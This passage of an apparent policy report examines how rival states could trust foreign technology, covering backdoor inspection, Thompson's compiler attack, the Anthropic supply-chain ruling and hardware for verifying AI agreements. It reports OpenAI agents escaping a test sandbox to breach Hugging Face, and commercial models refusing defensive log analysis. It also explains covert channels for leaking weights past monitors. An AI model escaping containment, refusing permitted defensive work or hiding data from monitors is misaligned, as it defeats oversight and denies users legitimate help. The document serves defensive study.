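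A denial deserves more weight if it is specific, because critics can try to disprove it. A denial from a listed company such as Nvidia also deserves more weight, because investors could sue if the company lied about something so important to its sales. Even a sincere denial can be wrong, though. An admission is much better evidence because a supplier rarely gains anything by making a false one.

A clean inspection reduces suspicion more than a denial does, though often not by much. Suppose inspectors find a real backdoor 30% of the time and never mistake an innocent flaw for one. They will catch 6 of the 20 bad products and pass the other 14, along with all 80 good ones. So 14 of the 94 products that pass have a backdoor, and a clean result lowers the buyer's suspicion from 20% to about 15%. In general, if *p* is the buyer's suspicion before the inspection and *d* is the chance of detecting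 a real backdoor, the suspicion after a clean result is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

To get the buyer's suspicion down to 1%, the inspectors would have to find about 96% of backdoors. A second inspection with a separate 30% chance of finding a backdoor would reduce the suspicion to about 11%, but a second team using the same methods will tend to miss the same things. The 30% is only an illustration. Nobody knows the true rate for backdoors planted by a skilled intelligence service, because the ones inspectors miss don't appear in any statistics.

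Whether 15% is low enough depends on how much the buyer could lose and how much switching would cost. A small business might reasonably keep the product. A defence ministry with a good alternative might switch even at 1%. A supplier can therefore offer real evidence of its honesty and still lose the sale.

Inspection also offers little protection against what a government might later order a supplier to do, which was the Commerce Department's main worry about Kaspersky. The company would have needed to show that it could not obey such an order, which is much harder than showing that it had not yet received one.

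### Why reading the source code is not enough

Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how a program can contain a backdoor that appears nowhere in its source code. His method used the compiler, the program that turns source code into a binary. Developers normally use the existing version of a compiler to build the next one.

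1. Thompson changed a compiler's source code so that whenever it compiled Unix's login program, it made the program accept an extra password that he knew. The login program's own source code still looked innocent, but anyone who read the compiler's source code could have spotted the change.
2. He added a second change, which made the compiler recognise when it was compiling a new copy of itself and insert both changes into the copy.
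3. He built this compiler, installed the binary as the official version, and deleted both changes from the source code.

After that, the source code of both programs was clean. But the installed compiler put the changes back into every new compiler it built, and every login program it compiled accepted Thompson's password. He concluded that people cannot fully trust code they did not write, however carefully they read it. He also warned that the same sort of trick would be even harder to find at a lower level of the machine, such as in the instructions built into a processor.

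Inspectors who rebuild a program themselves, as the British team tried to do with Huawei's, can still miss a backdoor if the supplier has tampered with the compiler they use. Their binary will match the supplier's because both contain the same backdoor.

The computer scientist David A. Wheeler published a test for Thompson's trick in 2005. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler is clean, the final binary should be identical to the one it produces when it compiles itself. The test misses the trick only if the second compiler contains a matching one, which is unlikely if a different organisation wrote it.

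Wheeler's test depends on reproducible builds. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same source code, tools and settings gets the same binary, bit for bit. Developers have to remove anything that varies between builds, such as the current time. This standard is stricter than the binary equivalence that British inspectors wanted from Huawei.

Reproducible builds let many people check the software, so a buyer does not have to rely on one team of inspectors. A supplier who gives one customer a special version risks being caught if that customer compares it with everyone else's. Reproducible builds also help an honest supplier notice a break-in. The Russian hackers who attacked SolarWinds inserted their code while the company's machines were building Orion, so a separate build from the original source code would have differed from the version the company shipped. But reproducible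 builds do not protect against a backdoor in the source code itself.

Hardware needs physical inspection, which can work well under the right conditions. In a 2023 experiment, Endres Puschner and colleagues made small changes to the design files of four chips, so that the manufactured chips no longer matched them. A second team photographed the chips under an electron microscope, compared the images with the files, and found 37 of the 40 changes. At that detection rate, a clean result would lower a 20% suspicion of tampering to about 2%.

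The experiment was easier than inspecting an H20 would be. The inspectors had the full design files, and even the most advanced of the four chips had much larger features than a modern AI chip. The comparison also catches only tampering after the design is finished, for example at a factory, because a backdoor added by the designer would be in the files too. Photographing a chip this way destroys it, so the buyer has to pick samples at random and assume that the rest are the same.

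### What a later update can undo

An inspection covers one version of a product. If a dishonest supplier knows that inspectors will examine the first version carefully, it has a strong incentive to send them a clean one and add a backdoor later. A good result on the first version is then very weak evidence that later versions are safe.

The buyer could refuse updates, but would soon be exposed to attacks that other customers were protected from. It could inspect each update before installing it, which is reasonable for a router that needs a few a year, but antivirus software may need several a day, and any delay gives attackers more time. The buyer could check new program code and let data through quickly, but the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 contained only configuration data and still crashed millions of computers.

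Suppliers can reduce the danger by recording every update in a public log. Each customer's machine can then refuse any update not in the log, which makes it hard to send a malicious version to one ministry without leaving a trace. This probably helps most against targeted spying. It does not help if the supplier sends everyone the same bad update and nobody examines it in time.

### The ruling against Anthropic

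In September 2026 an American court accepted an argument about a supplier's continuing control over its product in a case against a domestic company, Anthropic. The Pentagon had wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose, but the company refused to allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 3 March the Pentagon's head, Pete Hegseth, formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk. The government had previously given this label only to companies from adversary nations, such as Huawei, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic at Risk of Huawei-Like Ban After Pentagon Punishment* (2026).

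The Pentagon pointed out that Anthropic could change Claude's safeguards and weights, and feared that the company might disable the software. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation, though the company suggested this was a misunderstanding. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic told the court that it could not see, control or shut down its models once the Pentagon had deployed them, and that the Pentagon had the chance to test models before deployment.

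The appeals court in Washington upheld the label on 25 September by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's answer to the claim that there was no kill switch: the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The department would need new versions, and Anthropic's training would shape how each one behaved. On this reasoning, even a perfect inspection of the current model would not have been enough.

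The judges did not accuse Anthropic of bad faith. The law's definition of a supply-chain risk includes the danger that someone may "sabotage" a product, "extract data" or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that manipulation does not require a bad motive, so Anthropic's "noble intentions" made no difference. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was worried about deceptive and subversive acts and that the law did not cover a contractor that openly enforced limits on how customers could use its product. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from the technology trade association CCIA, similarly objects that the ruling turns a protection against foreign spying into a way to coerce suppliers.

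Henderson's distinction matters here because Kaspersky's critics feared secret misuse, whereas Anthropic had told the Pentagon in advance what it would not allow. But the majority's point about new versions applies to almost any supplier that keeps improving its product. If a supplier's continuing control is the danger, even an honest and transparent American company can fail the test.

The ruling may not last. In August a federal court in California had set aside a similar label, which the Pentagon had imposed under a narrower law, as unconstitutional retaliation. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the court will agree, because it has reversed several earlier rulings that favoured the government.

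### Are the bans mainly protectionism?

Nearly every ban helps some competitor, which raises the suspicion that security is an excuse for protectionism. *Protection for Sale* (1994), by Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman, models a government that cares about both the public's welfare and the money it gets from organised industries. In the model, industries that lobby receive protection from foreign competitors, and consumers pay for it through higher prices. In 1999, Pinelopi Goldberg and Giovanni Maggi tested the model on American trade barriers and found roughly the predicted pattern, but they estimated that the government cared far more about general welfare than about contributions.

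Protecting domestic industry is a poor explanation for Britain's ban on Huawei, because Britain had no large maker of 5G base stations. The United States had none either, and the likely winners were Swedish and Finnish companies. Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, told Parliament that Britain's restrictions would delay 5G by two to three years in total and cost up to £2 billion. A wish to please the United States may be a better explanation.

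A protectionist ban should hit foreign competitors in general, while a security ban should concentrate on suppliers from rival states. The United States banned Kaspersky but left Bitdefender, from Romania, and ESET, from Slovakia, free to sell antivirus software to Americans, so its ban looks like a decision about Russia. China's order to state-funded data centres covered all foreign AI chips and looks more like industrial policy. Its order on security software falls between the two.

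This test is imperfect because a government may protect its industry only against rivals to avoid annoying its allies. China also has few friendly countries that could sell it advanced chips, so a ban on all foreign chips differs little from a ban on American ones.

Political scientists offer a reason to avoid a rival's products even when no domestic company makes a substitute. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued that a state with power over the central points of a global network can use them to gather information or to cut others off, as American rules cut Huawei off from chips. A government that has seen this happen to another country can recognize the risk of dependence without pressure from a domestic lobby.

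Security and commercial motives can also support each other. The economist Bruce Yandle described this in 1983 using laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists wanted the laws for moral reasons, and bootleggers wanted them to keep legal sellers from competing. Politicians could please both groups while citing only the moral reasons. Similarly, a Chinese security official may sincerely fear an American chip while a Chinese chipmaker quietly welcomes a ban on it.

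Protectionism probably explains much of China's policy on chips, some of its order on security software, and little of Britain's decision on Huawei. It does not explain the label on Anthropic. The California court's finding of retaliation shows that a security argument can also hide motives other than trade.

### When states use a rival's technology anyway

States often accept a rival's technology when they have no good substitute. From 2002 the American Atlas V rocket, which launched many military satellites, used Russian RD-180 engines. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Congress moved to end the purchases, but in 2016 it allowed up to 18 more engines because an American replacement was not ready. Russia stopped deliveries and technical support in 2022. By then the Americans had the engines they needed for the remaining flights, so a cutoff, which had been their main worry, could do much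 less harm.

China's approval of some H200 imports in January 2026 follows the same pattern. So does the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, although the supplier was domestic. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government defended the blacklisting in court in May while trying to work out how to use Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful model at the time, against cyber threats. A government that distrusts a supplier has a reason to pay for an alternative, but one may not be available.

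A buyer may also accept a rival's product if the buyer can run it entirely under its own control. This is possible with an open-weight AI model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. In July 2026 Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, used a Chinese open-weight model called GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in. OpenAI later established that the attackers were its own AI agents, which had got out of an isolated test environment and were looking for help with the test.

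Some accounts give the Chinese model a leading role in stopping the OpenAI agent. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, writes that the model, made by the Beijing company Z.ai, helped to contain the agent. Shen (2026) credits the model with containing the hack in the headline *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Zhipu is another name for Z.ai). AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) describes the model as a means to "rein in" the agent, but then reports that Hugging Face used it to analyse data.

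The companies' own accounts support only the more modest version. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an automated monitoring system detected the intrusion with the help of an unnamed language model. Staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attackers with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies these models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Staff then used GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

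Hugging Face removed the attackers by closing the flaws they had used, rebuilding the affected machines and cancelling stolen credentials. It does not credit GLM-5.2 with any of this. The model's log analysis identified which credentials the attackers had touched, so it may well have helped staff decide which to cancel. But EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026) places that analysis after the team had contained the intrusion.

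The dates also count against the idea that the model stopped the agents. OpenAI's technical report puts the compromise of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, when it still did not know which AI model was behind the attack. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside its own systems on 19 July and began to contain it the next day.

Even so, an American company chose a Chinese model for sensitive security work, with good reason. The logs and stolen credentials stayed on its own computers, and Z.ai could not see the work, change the model halfway through or refuse to continue. The commercial American models refused the work. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, said that their safeguards had "impaired defensive security", according to Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026). Hugging Face was more careful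 and wrote that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on such models.

A model run locally can still be dangerous, because its maker could have trained it to behave badly in rare situations, for example by overlooking the traces of a particular group of hackers. Nobody knows how to rule this out by reading the weights. *How OpenAI hacked Hugging Face*, by the security company PromptArmor, makes the general point that worries about backdoors remain. Hugging Face could at least compare the model's conclusions with the original log. A company that let the model change its security settings directly would take a much bigger risk, because the model could do damage before anyone had checked its work.

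## Designs for AI hardware that both rivals could trust

Nobody has yet built AI hardware that two rival states both trust. Researchers have proposed several designs, mostly to let states check that each other's data centres comply with an agreement on AI, such as a limit on the size of new models. Each state would have to let equipment that its rival trusts into some of its most secret buildings, which raises the same problem that Pakistan had with American locks. Some researchers want a security chip that both sides can examine until they are satisfied. Others doubt that this is possible and would have each side bring its own machines, which would check each other.

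### What current AI chips can prove

Whoever controls a computer can normally read the data it is processing. Confidential computing prevents this by keeping data encrypted except inside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment. A customer could then run a secret model on chips rented from a cloud company without the company's staff being able to copy it.

The customer first needs evidence that the chip really works this way, which is the purpose of attestation. Nvidia's H100 has the necessary parts, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The process works roughly like this:

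1. At the factory, the maker fuses secret keys into the chip.
2. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware carries the maker's signature.
3. When the customer asks, the chip signs a statement about what it is and what software it is running.
4. The customer's software checks the signature, then follows a chain of certificates back to the maker, which vouches that the key belongs to a genuine chip.

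Attestation protects the customer against a dishonest cloud company, which does not have the keys, but not against a dishonest maker, because it shows only that the maker vouches for the chip. Nvidia could in principle put a genuine key into a chip that secretly copies data, and the chip would still pass attestation.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that the design does not stop a chipmaker and a spy agency from producing valid attestations together. They might not be able to read data on a genuine chip already running, but they could add a fake chip to a network, perhaps without anyone noticing. If a Chinese company then sent its model weights to a thousand attested chips, a single fake among them could copy the weights.

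China could ask that all firmware on Nvidia's chips carry a Chinese signature as well as Nvidia's. Nvidia could then no longer change the firmware alone, but Chinese engineers would still have to trust what Nvidia told them about the chips' circuits. Americans would have the same problem with a Huawei chip that carried Huawei's keys.

Honest chipmakers can also make mistakes. A flaw in Intel processors called ÆPIC Leak let attackers extract secrets from running programs and forge attestations, using only software. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warned in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that existing AI chips might not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. They wrote the report at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*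 still called the gap between commercial attestation and a version that could resist states "substantial", though narrowing. Chipmakers designed commercial attestation for clouds that many customers share, but a state that owns the data centre can take a chip to a laboratory and attack it there.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious plan, called flexHEG, that would put a second chip next to the AI chip to monitor it.

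Each AI chip, or small group of chips, would sit in a sealed enclosure with a "guarantee processor". All data to or from the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could inspect the data, encrypt it and sign statements about it. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the secret keys on both chips. It could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses.

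A flexHEG device could check or prove several things:

- roughly where the chip is
- that the computing used to train a model stayed below an agreed limit, without giving the exact amount
- how a model did on a safety test, without showing the model to the testers or the test to the developer
- that model weights leave the enclosure only in encrypted form, which only approved devices can decrypt

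Such hardware could not show how people use the results of a computation. A model that searches a program for vulnerabilities does much the same computation whether its user wants to repair them or exploit them.

In the mildest version, the device only proves claims, and other states decide what to do if a claim is false or missing. A stricter version could also enforce rules by blocking forbidden work. The power to write those rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states. For an international agreement, Petrie and colleagues suggest that every rule change require signatures from certain key states or a large majority of members.

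A device that enforces rules in this way contains a disclosed kill switch. Guarantee processors might stop the AI chip from working unless they installed new firmware every three months or so. A powerful state could threaten to withhold its signature from the next update. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose extending the deadline when states disagree and including a basic set of rules to fall back on. That should help, but a government that fears a hidden means of disabling its chips may not want a visible one either. The version that only proves claims would be much easier to accept.

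Both sides would have to trust the guarantee processor, the enclosure and the factories that make them. They would not need to trust the AI chip as much, since any messages from a backdoor in it would have to get past the guarantee processor. A compromised guarantee processor, however, could sign false claims or leak the data it handles. Aarne and Petrie note that a thief might need to compromise only one device to steal a powerful model.

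Petrie and colleagues expect strong physical security and good verification methods to take several years to develop. Early versions might use the confidential computing in existing chips, a custom network card as the guarantee processor, and ordinary locks, seals and cameras. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one type of flexHEG in less than two years and then add it to chips already in use.

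### How the designers answer the fear of backdoors

Petrie and colleagues would publish the full design so that every state could study it. Engineers could start from open-source security chips such as OpenTitan and Caliptra. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that the guarantee processor could be a separate piece of silicon. This would let states examine it without seeing the design of the AI chip. The paper also suggests certifying the processor under a scheme similar to FIPS 140-3, an American standard for security hardware. China would presumably want some say in who certified it.

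An open design makes a backdoor harder to hide but does not rule one out. Aarne and Petrie mention the suspicion that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, both of which anyone could read. They describe three ways to get further:

- **Reviewing an existing design.** Experts from each side go through it and ask the designers to justify every choice. This is the quickest way to start, but commercial designers work to tight deadlines and do not usually plan for attacks by states.
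- **Designing a new one together.** A participant who wanted an odd feature would have to explain to suspicious colleagues why it was better than the alternatives. Aarne and Petrie think the enclosure may need this most, because engineers have no mathematical way to prove that a seal is secure, as they sometimes can with software.
- **Using parts from both sides.** Each bloc makes its own guarantee processor to the same specification, and all data passes through both. If their outputs differ, the device locks. A false claim would then require both processors to be compromised in the same way.

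The two-processor design is attractive for states that cannot agree on anything else. A third country could also rely on it, as long as the two blocs did not collude. In an example from Aarne and Petrie, the design raises the cost of the security parts from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's cost. The circuit that compares the processors' outputs still needs an enclosure that both sides trust. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one enclosure inside another, each from a different bloc.

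The design protects secrets and prevents false claims, but it could also give each side a kill switch. If a mismatch locks the device, either supplier could stop the chips by making its own processor give a wrong answer.

Another option is for each bloc to make the enclosures for the other's chips. American and Chinese engineers would each have every reason to build a seal that the other country could not open undetected. The chips' user would have to keep the enclosure's maker away from them, in case the maker had built in a way to open the enclosure. Aarne and Petrie would not extend this arrangement to guarantee processors, because a bloc could hide a flaw in them that let it restrict its rival's chips.

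### Watching the factory and dismantling samples

A good design is of little use if the factory makes a different chip. Aarne and Petrie propose putting cameras and staff from each major bloc in the factory, and locking the machines so that they can produce only the agreed chip. Separate organisations would test every guarantee processor. Inspectors would then take a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand, attack them, dismantle them and photograph the chips in detail.

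If inspectors sample a fraction *p* of devices and a cheat has tampered with *n* of them, the chance that the sample includes at least one tampered device is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If inspectors sample one device in a thousand, this chance is 63% with 1,000 tampered devices and 95% with 3,000. A state that wanted to train a large model in secret would need to tamper with many chips, so it would run a serious risk of inspectors sampling at least one of them.

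Sampling is much less effective against theft. If one tampered device is enough to steal a model, sampling has only a 0.1% chance of catching it. Aarne and Petrie also propose allocating finished devices to customers at random, so that anyone who tampered with a batch could not count on it reaching the intended data centre.

The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise tampering when they see it. If they miss it half the time, the 63% falls to 39%. Researchers have made a malicious chip that inspectors might miss even with an electron microscope. They altered only its dopants, the traces of other elements that determine how silicon conducts electricity, which added no components and left the layout unchanged.

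The most advanced chips are the hardest to check. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) considers it infeasible to verify such a chip's whole structure after manufacture, except perhaps by methods that destroy it. The paper favors putting the checks in separate, simpler devices, which older factories could make under joint supervision. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the available methods and finds that none is enough on its own. It recommends combining several, concentrating on the chips where an attack would do most damage, and having neutral bodies do the checking.

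### Trusted data centres and the six layers

Scher and Thiergart looked for ways to check compliance with an agreement without waiting for a new chip. In one of their methods, a data centre records the work its chips have done, and the other side repeats a random part of that work to check the record. The other side has to do this in a data centre that both sides trust, because the work involves secret models and data.

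Both sides would have to trust everything in that building that could affect the result or leak a secret, including chips made by an American or Chinese company. Inspectors could visit, install cameras and count the chips, but they could not see inside them. A compromised machine might approve a false record or copy the models it was supposed to check. Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order" and think it could take years of joint work.

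A much simpler proposal is to limit how fast data can move between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast connections inside it and a slow one to the outside. The slow connection would be enough to send answers to customers but not to train a large model efficiently with other groups. Inspectors would need to examine the cables and watch the room, but would not need to see any code. The check would fail if they missed an extra cable.

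Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper mostly by researchers at RAND, tried to avoid relying on any single component. They describe six layers of verification, each of which should be able to detect violations on its own:

1. **Security features in AI chips**, such as attestation. These give the most detailed view, but the chip's maker has to be trustworthy. Inspectors could scan a chip and compare it with the published design, though researchers still have to develop a good way to do this.
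2. **Network taps**, which copy the data passing between chips. Both sides could vet these devices before adding them to an existing data centre.
3. **Sensors** that measure things such as power use, to check that the declared work accounts for everything the chips did. Engineers could add these to existing data centres too.
4. **Whistleblower programmes**, which depend on somebody who knows about a violation being willing to report it.
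5. **Interviews with staff**, which depend on their being unable to lie convincingly.
6. **National intelligence**, which each state gathers with its own people and equipment. It needs no help from the rival, but other countries cannot easily check the findings.

If one layer fails, the others should still work. If each of the six layers independently had a 40% chance of catching a violation, a violation would escape all of them less than 5% of the time. This makes the approach more promising than a search for one perfect chip, particularly because the last three layers need no new technology.

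The technical layers are less independent than they appear in the list. Baker and colleagues say that both the taps and the sensors need small trusted computing clusters to analyse what they record. One compromised cluster could therefore undermine two layers. Harack and colleagues' proposal has a similar problem. It uses two systems with different roots of trust, one based on confidential computing and the other on network devices, but both send their evidence to the same neutral data centre.

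The studies also differ on how long the work would take, partly because they consider different milestones. Harack and colleagues think engineers might build and deploy separate checking devices in as little as several months, and that a full system for data centres might be possible within a few years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues give no timeline and expect that cheats could get round the hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress.

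### Devices from each side that check each other

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, argued against trying to make complex chips that both rivals trust. Cankaya points out that specialists in nuclear arms control have tried to build such electronics for three decades and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. In Cankaya's design, each side trusts only its own processors. The parts that both must trust are physical ones, such as enclosures and optical splitters. The simplest splitter is made of glass fibres fused together so that light from one goes into two, and an inspector can check it with a microscope.

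Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, worked out one part of the system in detail. It is a gateway for all the data that enters or leaves a data centre. Suppose that China owns the data centre and the United States wants to check it:

1. The gateway overwrites parts of each data packet that could hide a message, such as unused space in the header. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that nobody can send a code through their timing.
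2. Some parts of a header have to be random. Either country could hide a message in them if it chose the numbers, so each commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two.
3. A processor that the Americans trust calculates a hash of the data. This is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes, but does not reveal the data.
4. Only the hashes go to the United States. A splitter gives China a copy of the signal, so that it can calculate the same hashes itself and see that nothing else is leaving.
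5. A Chinese device sends the hashes on with new timing, in case the American processor has hidden a message in the original timing. Another splitter lets the Americans check that the Chinese device has not changed the hashes.

Later, the Americans can pick some hashes at random and require China to produce the original data for a check in a secure facility. If China had altered the data, the hashes would not match.

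An American backdoor in the hash processor could read Chinese secrets but would have trouble sending them out, because China monitors the processor's only cable. A rigged Chinese device could block or change the hashes, but the Americans would notice. Having two suppliers helps more here than it does with a lock, because each can detect the other's cheating without understanding the other's chip.

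The secure facility is harder. Cankaya would put at least three small clusters in it, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, with different hardware and software. Each would repeat the sampled work, and no result would leave the facility unless the clusters' results matched. This replaces the jointly trusted machines that Scher and Thiergart's design needed. But the American cluster would handle Chinese model weights, and Cankaya warns that leaking even a few bits could matter. A malicious machine could leak one bit by causing a mismatch, so the two countries would have to agree on how many mismatches to tolerate. The facility might be as small as three racks of computers, which would make it practical to guard very closely.

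Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a computation was done correctly without revealing the secret data in it, might eventually make the facility unnecessary. They are still slow. In one published test, a single Nvidia A100 chip took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (pieces of text). This may matter less because the Americans would check only random samples. If one record in a thousand is false, about 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, however large the data centre is.

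### Prototypes, costs and gaps in 2026

The gateway exists only as a design and a simulation. The simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical connection at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, roughly 2,500 times as much. That speed seems achievable, since researchers at Rice University had already built a device that removes hidden messages from traffic at about the required rate. But they built it by reprogramming a commercial network switch, which a rival state would have little reason to trust. Nobody has yet built a version with its functions fixed in simple hardware.

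Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration gateway would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with the parts costing less than the labour. Cankaya's target is for the whole system to cost less than 10% of the price of the AI hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install. No one has tested whether these targets can be met. The engineering company Amodo Design has compared ways of tapping data-centre networks and run early experiments on proving that a machine's memory has been wiped.

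The biggest known weakness is in the AI's own answers. Because of small rounding differences, repeating a computation does not always give the same words, so a dishonest operator could hide information in the choice of words. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the operator could hide 0.1 bits per token this way. A cluster of 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens per second each could then send out 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case, in which the whole cluster is busy and the operator controls every answer.

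Developers could close most of this gap by making the computation exactly repeatable. The Chinese company DeepSeek released code that does this in 2026, apparently with little loss of speed. Cankaya has also reproduced the rounding of a small model, Qwen3 4B, in software, so inspectors might not need the same chips as the operator. That program is an early version and has not been optimized.

Guards and sensors would also have to stop anyone from bypassing the gateway by radio or through the power lines. A state could secretly practise such an attack on a copy of the equipment, but the attack would have to work every time on the real equipment, because a single detected attempt could expose the cheating. Even a perfect gateway would reveal nothing about a data centre the other side did not know about. A reader of *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, the online version of Cankaya's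 paper, objected that both sides would still need a trusted way to track chips. Cankaya agreed and said the solutions were more political than technical.

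## What rivals could share to protect model weights

The American and Chinese governments both say they want to keep powerful AI models away from criminals and terrorists. In May 2026 they planned a protocol for this, but they have announced nothing since then that clearly covers the theft of model weights.

### The 2026 protocol and what it covers

During President Trump's visit to Beijing, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, announced a plan to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). A few days later, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two countries' presidents had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

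Bessent's words could include theft, since stealing the weights is one way of getting hold of a model. But in the Reuters report carried by TechCentral, the aim was to keep non-state actors from "exploiting" the models. This sounds more like ordinary misuse, such as a criminal asking a commercial chatbot for help with a hack. Refusals and account closures can limit such misuse, but they do not stop a thief who has the weights.

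In September the United States and China set up regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both governments' statements. The theft of a dangerous model could count as an incident. But neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In November Bessent said the talks would also cover methods for testing models, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported.

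Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails" but did not explain them. By early December neither government appeared to have published a protocol. Their public statements have addressed misuse, accidents and military decisions, and have covered theft at most by implication. The presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

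China has a good reason to care how well American companies guard their weights. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and that it would not release the model publicly. It let selected organisations use Mythos to repair their own systems. By July about 150 organisations in 15 countries had access, but no Chinese organisation did. A gang that stole Mythos could use it to attack Chinese banks that had never been able to use it for defence.

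The United States has less reason to worry about model weights being stolen from Chinese companies, because most of them release open-weight models, which nobody needs to steal. Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes Silicon Valley's shock at how close Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K3 came to the best American models. Guarding weights keeps dangerous abilities from criminals only if the secret models can do things that the published ones cannot. The United States would have more reason to worry if Chinese companies began to keep their best models private.

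### What protecting weights involves

Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, described five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level should probably stop a particular kind of attacker:

1. An amateur with little time or money.
2. A professional hacker looking for easy targets.
3. A criminal syndicate or a disloyal employee. RAND had in mind about ten experienced people working for several months with up to $1 million.
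4. A routine operation by a leading intelligence agency.
5. An operation that one of the most capable agencies treats as a top priority, perhaps with 1,000 people and $1 billion.

The two governments share an interest mostly in the first three levels. At levels 4 and 5, a developer tries to keep out states, including any state that helped it. An American agency that hoped to copy a Chinese military model would not want American engineers to help China reach level 5. The governments' interests also conflict somewhat at the lower levels, because many measures against criminals hinder intelligence agencies too.

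RAND identified 38 ways to attack a developer. Defences include keeping few copies of the weights, vetting the people with access, restricting how other software can reach the model, and hiring hackers to test these protections.

Limiting how fast data can leave a computer cluster also helps. If a training cluster can send out only one megabit per second, copying a one-terabyte model takes about three months, which gives the company time to notice. This is harder for clusters that serve customers, since they have to send out answers all day.

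### Which kinds of cooperation are least risky

Bucknall and colleagues assessed four areas of AI safety in which rivals might work together: protocols, verification, infrastructure and evaluations. They considered four ways in which cooperation could harm a participant:

- It could make AI more capable everywhere, including in harmful ways.
- It could improve the rival's AI more than the participant's own.
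- It could expose secrets about other sensitive technology, such as the weak points in a country's computer networks.
- It could give the rival a chance to do damage, for example by putting a backdoor in a shared system.

Bucknall and colleagues judged protocols and verification to be easier areas than the other two. A protocol here means a written procedure or standard. If it records what both sides already know, neither learns much that would improve its models, and neither needs access to the other's computers. The participants can also leave out sensitive details. The main danger is that a country will shape a standard to favour its own companies. The researchers think Chinese participants have done this with some telecoms standards, but that such abuse is the exception.

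Verification, such as checking how much computing a company used to train a model, can reveal less than an open-ended investigation. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let countries fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. But inspectors in a data centre might notice what security systems it has, and a state that helped design a checking tool could build in a way to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying people who find flaws.

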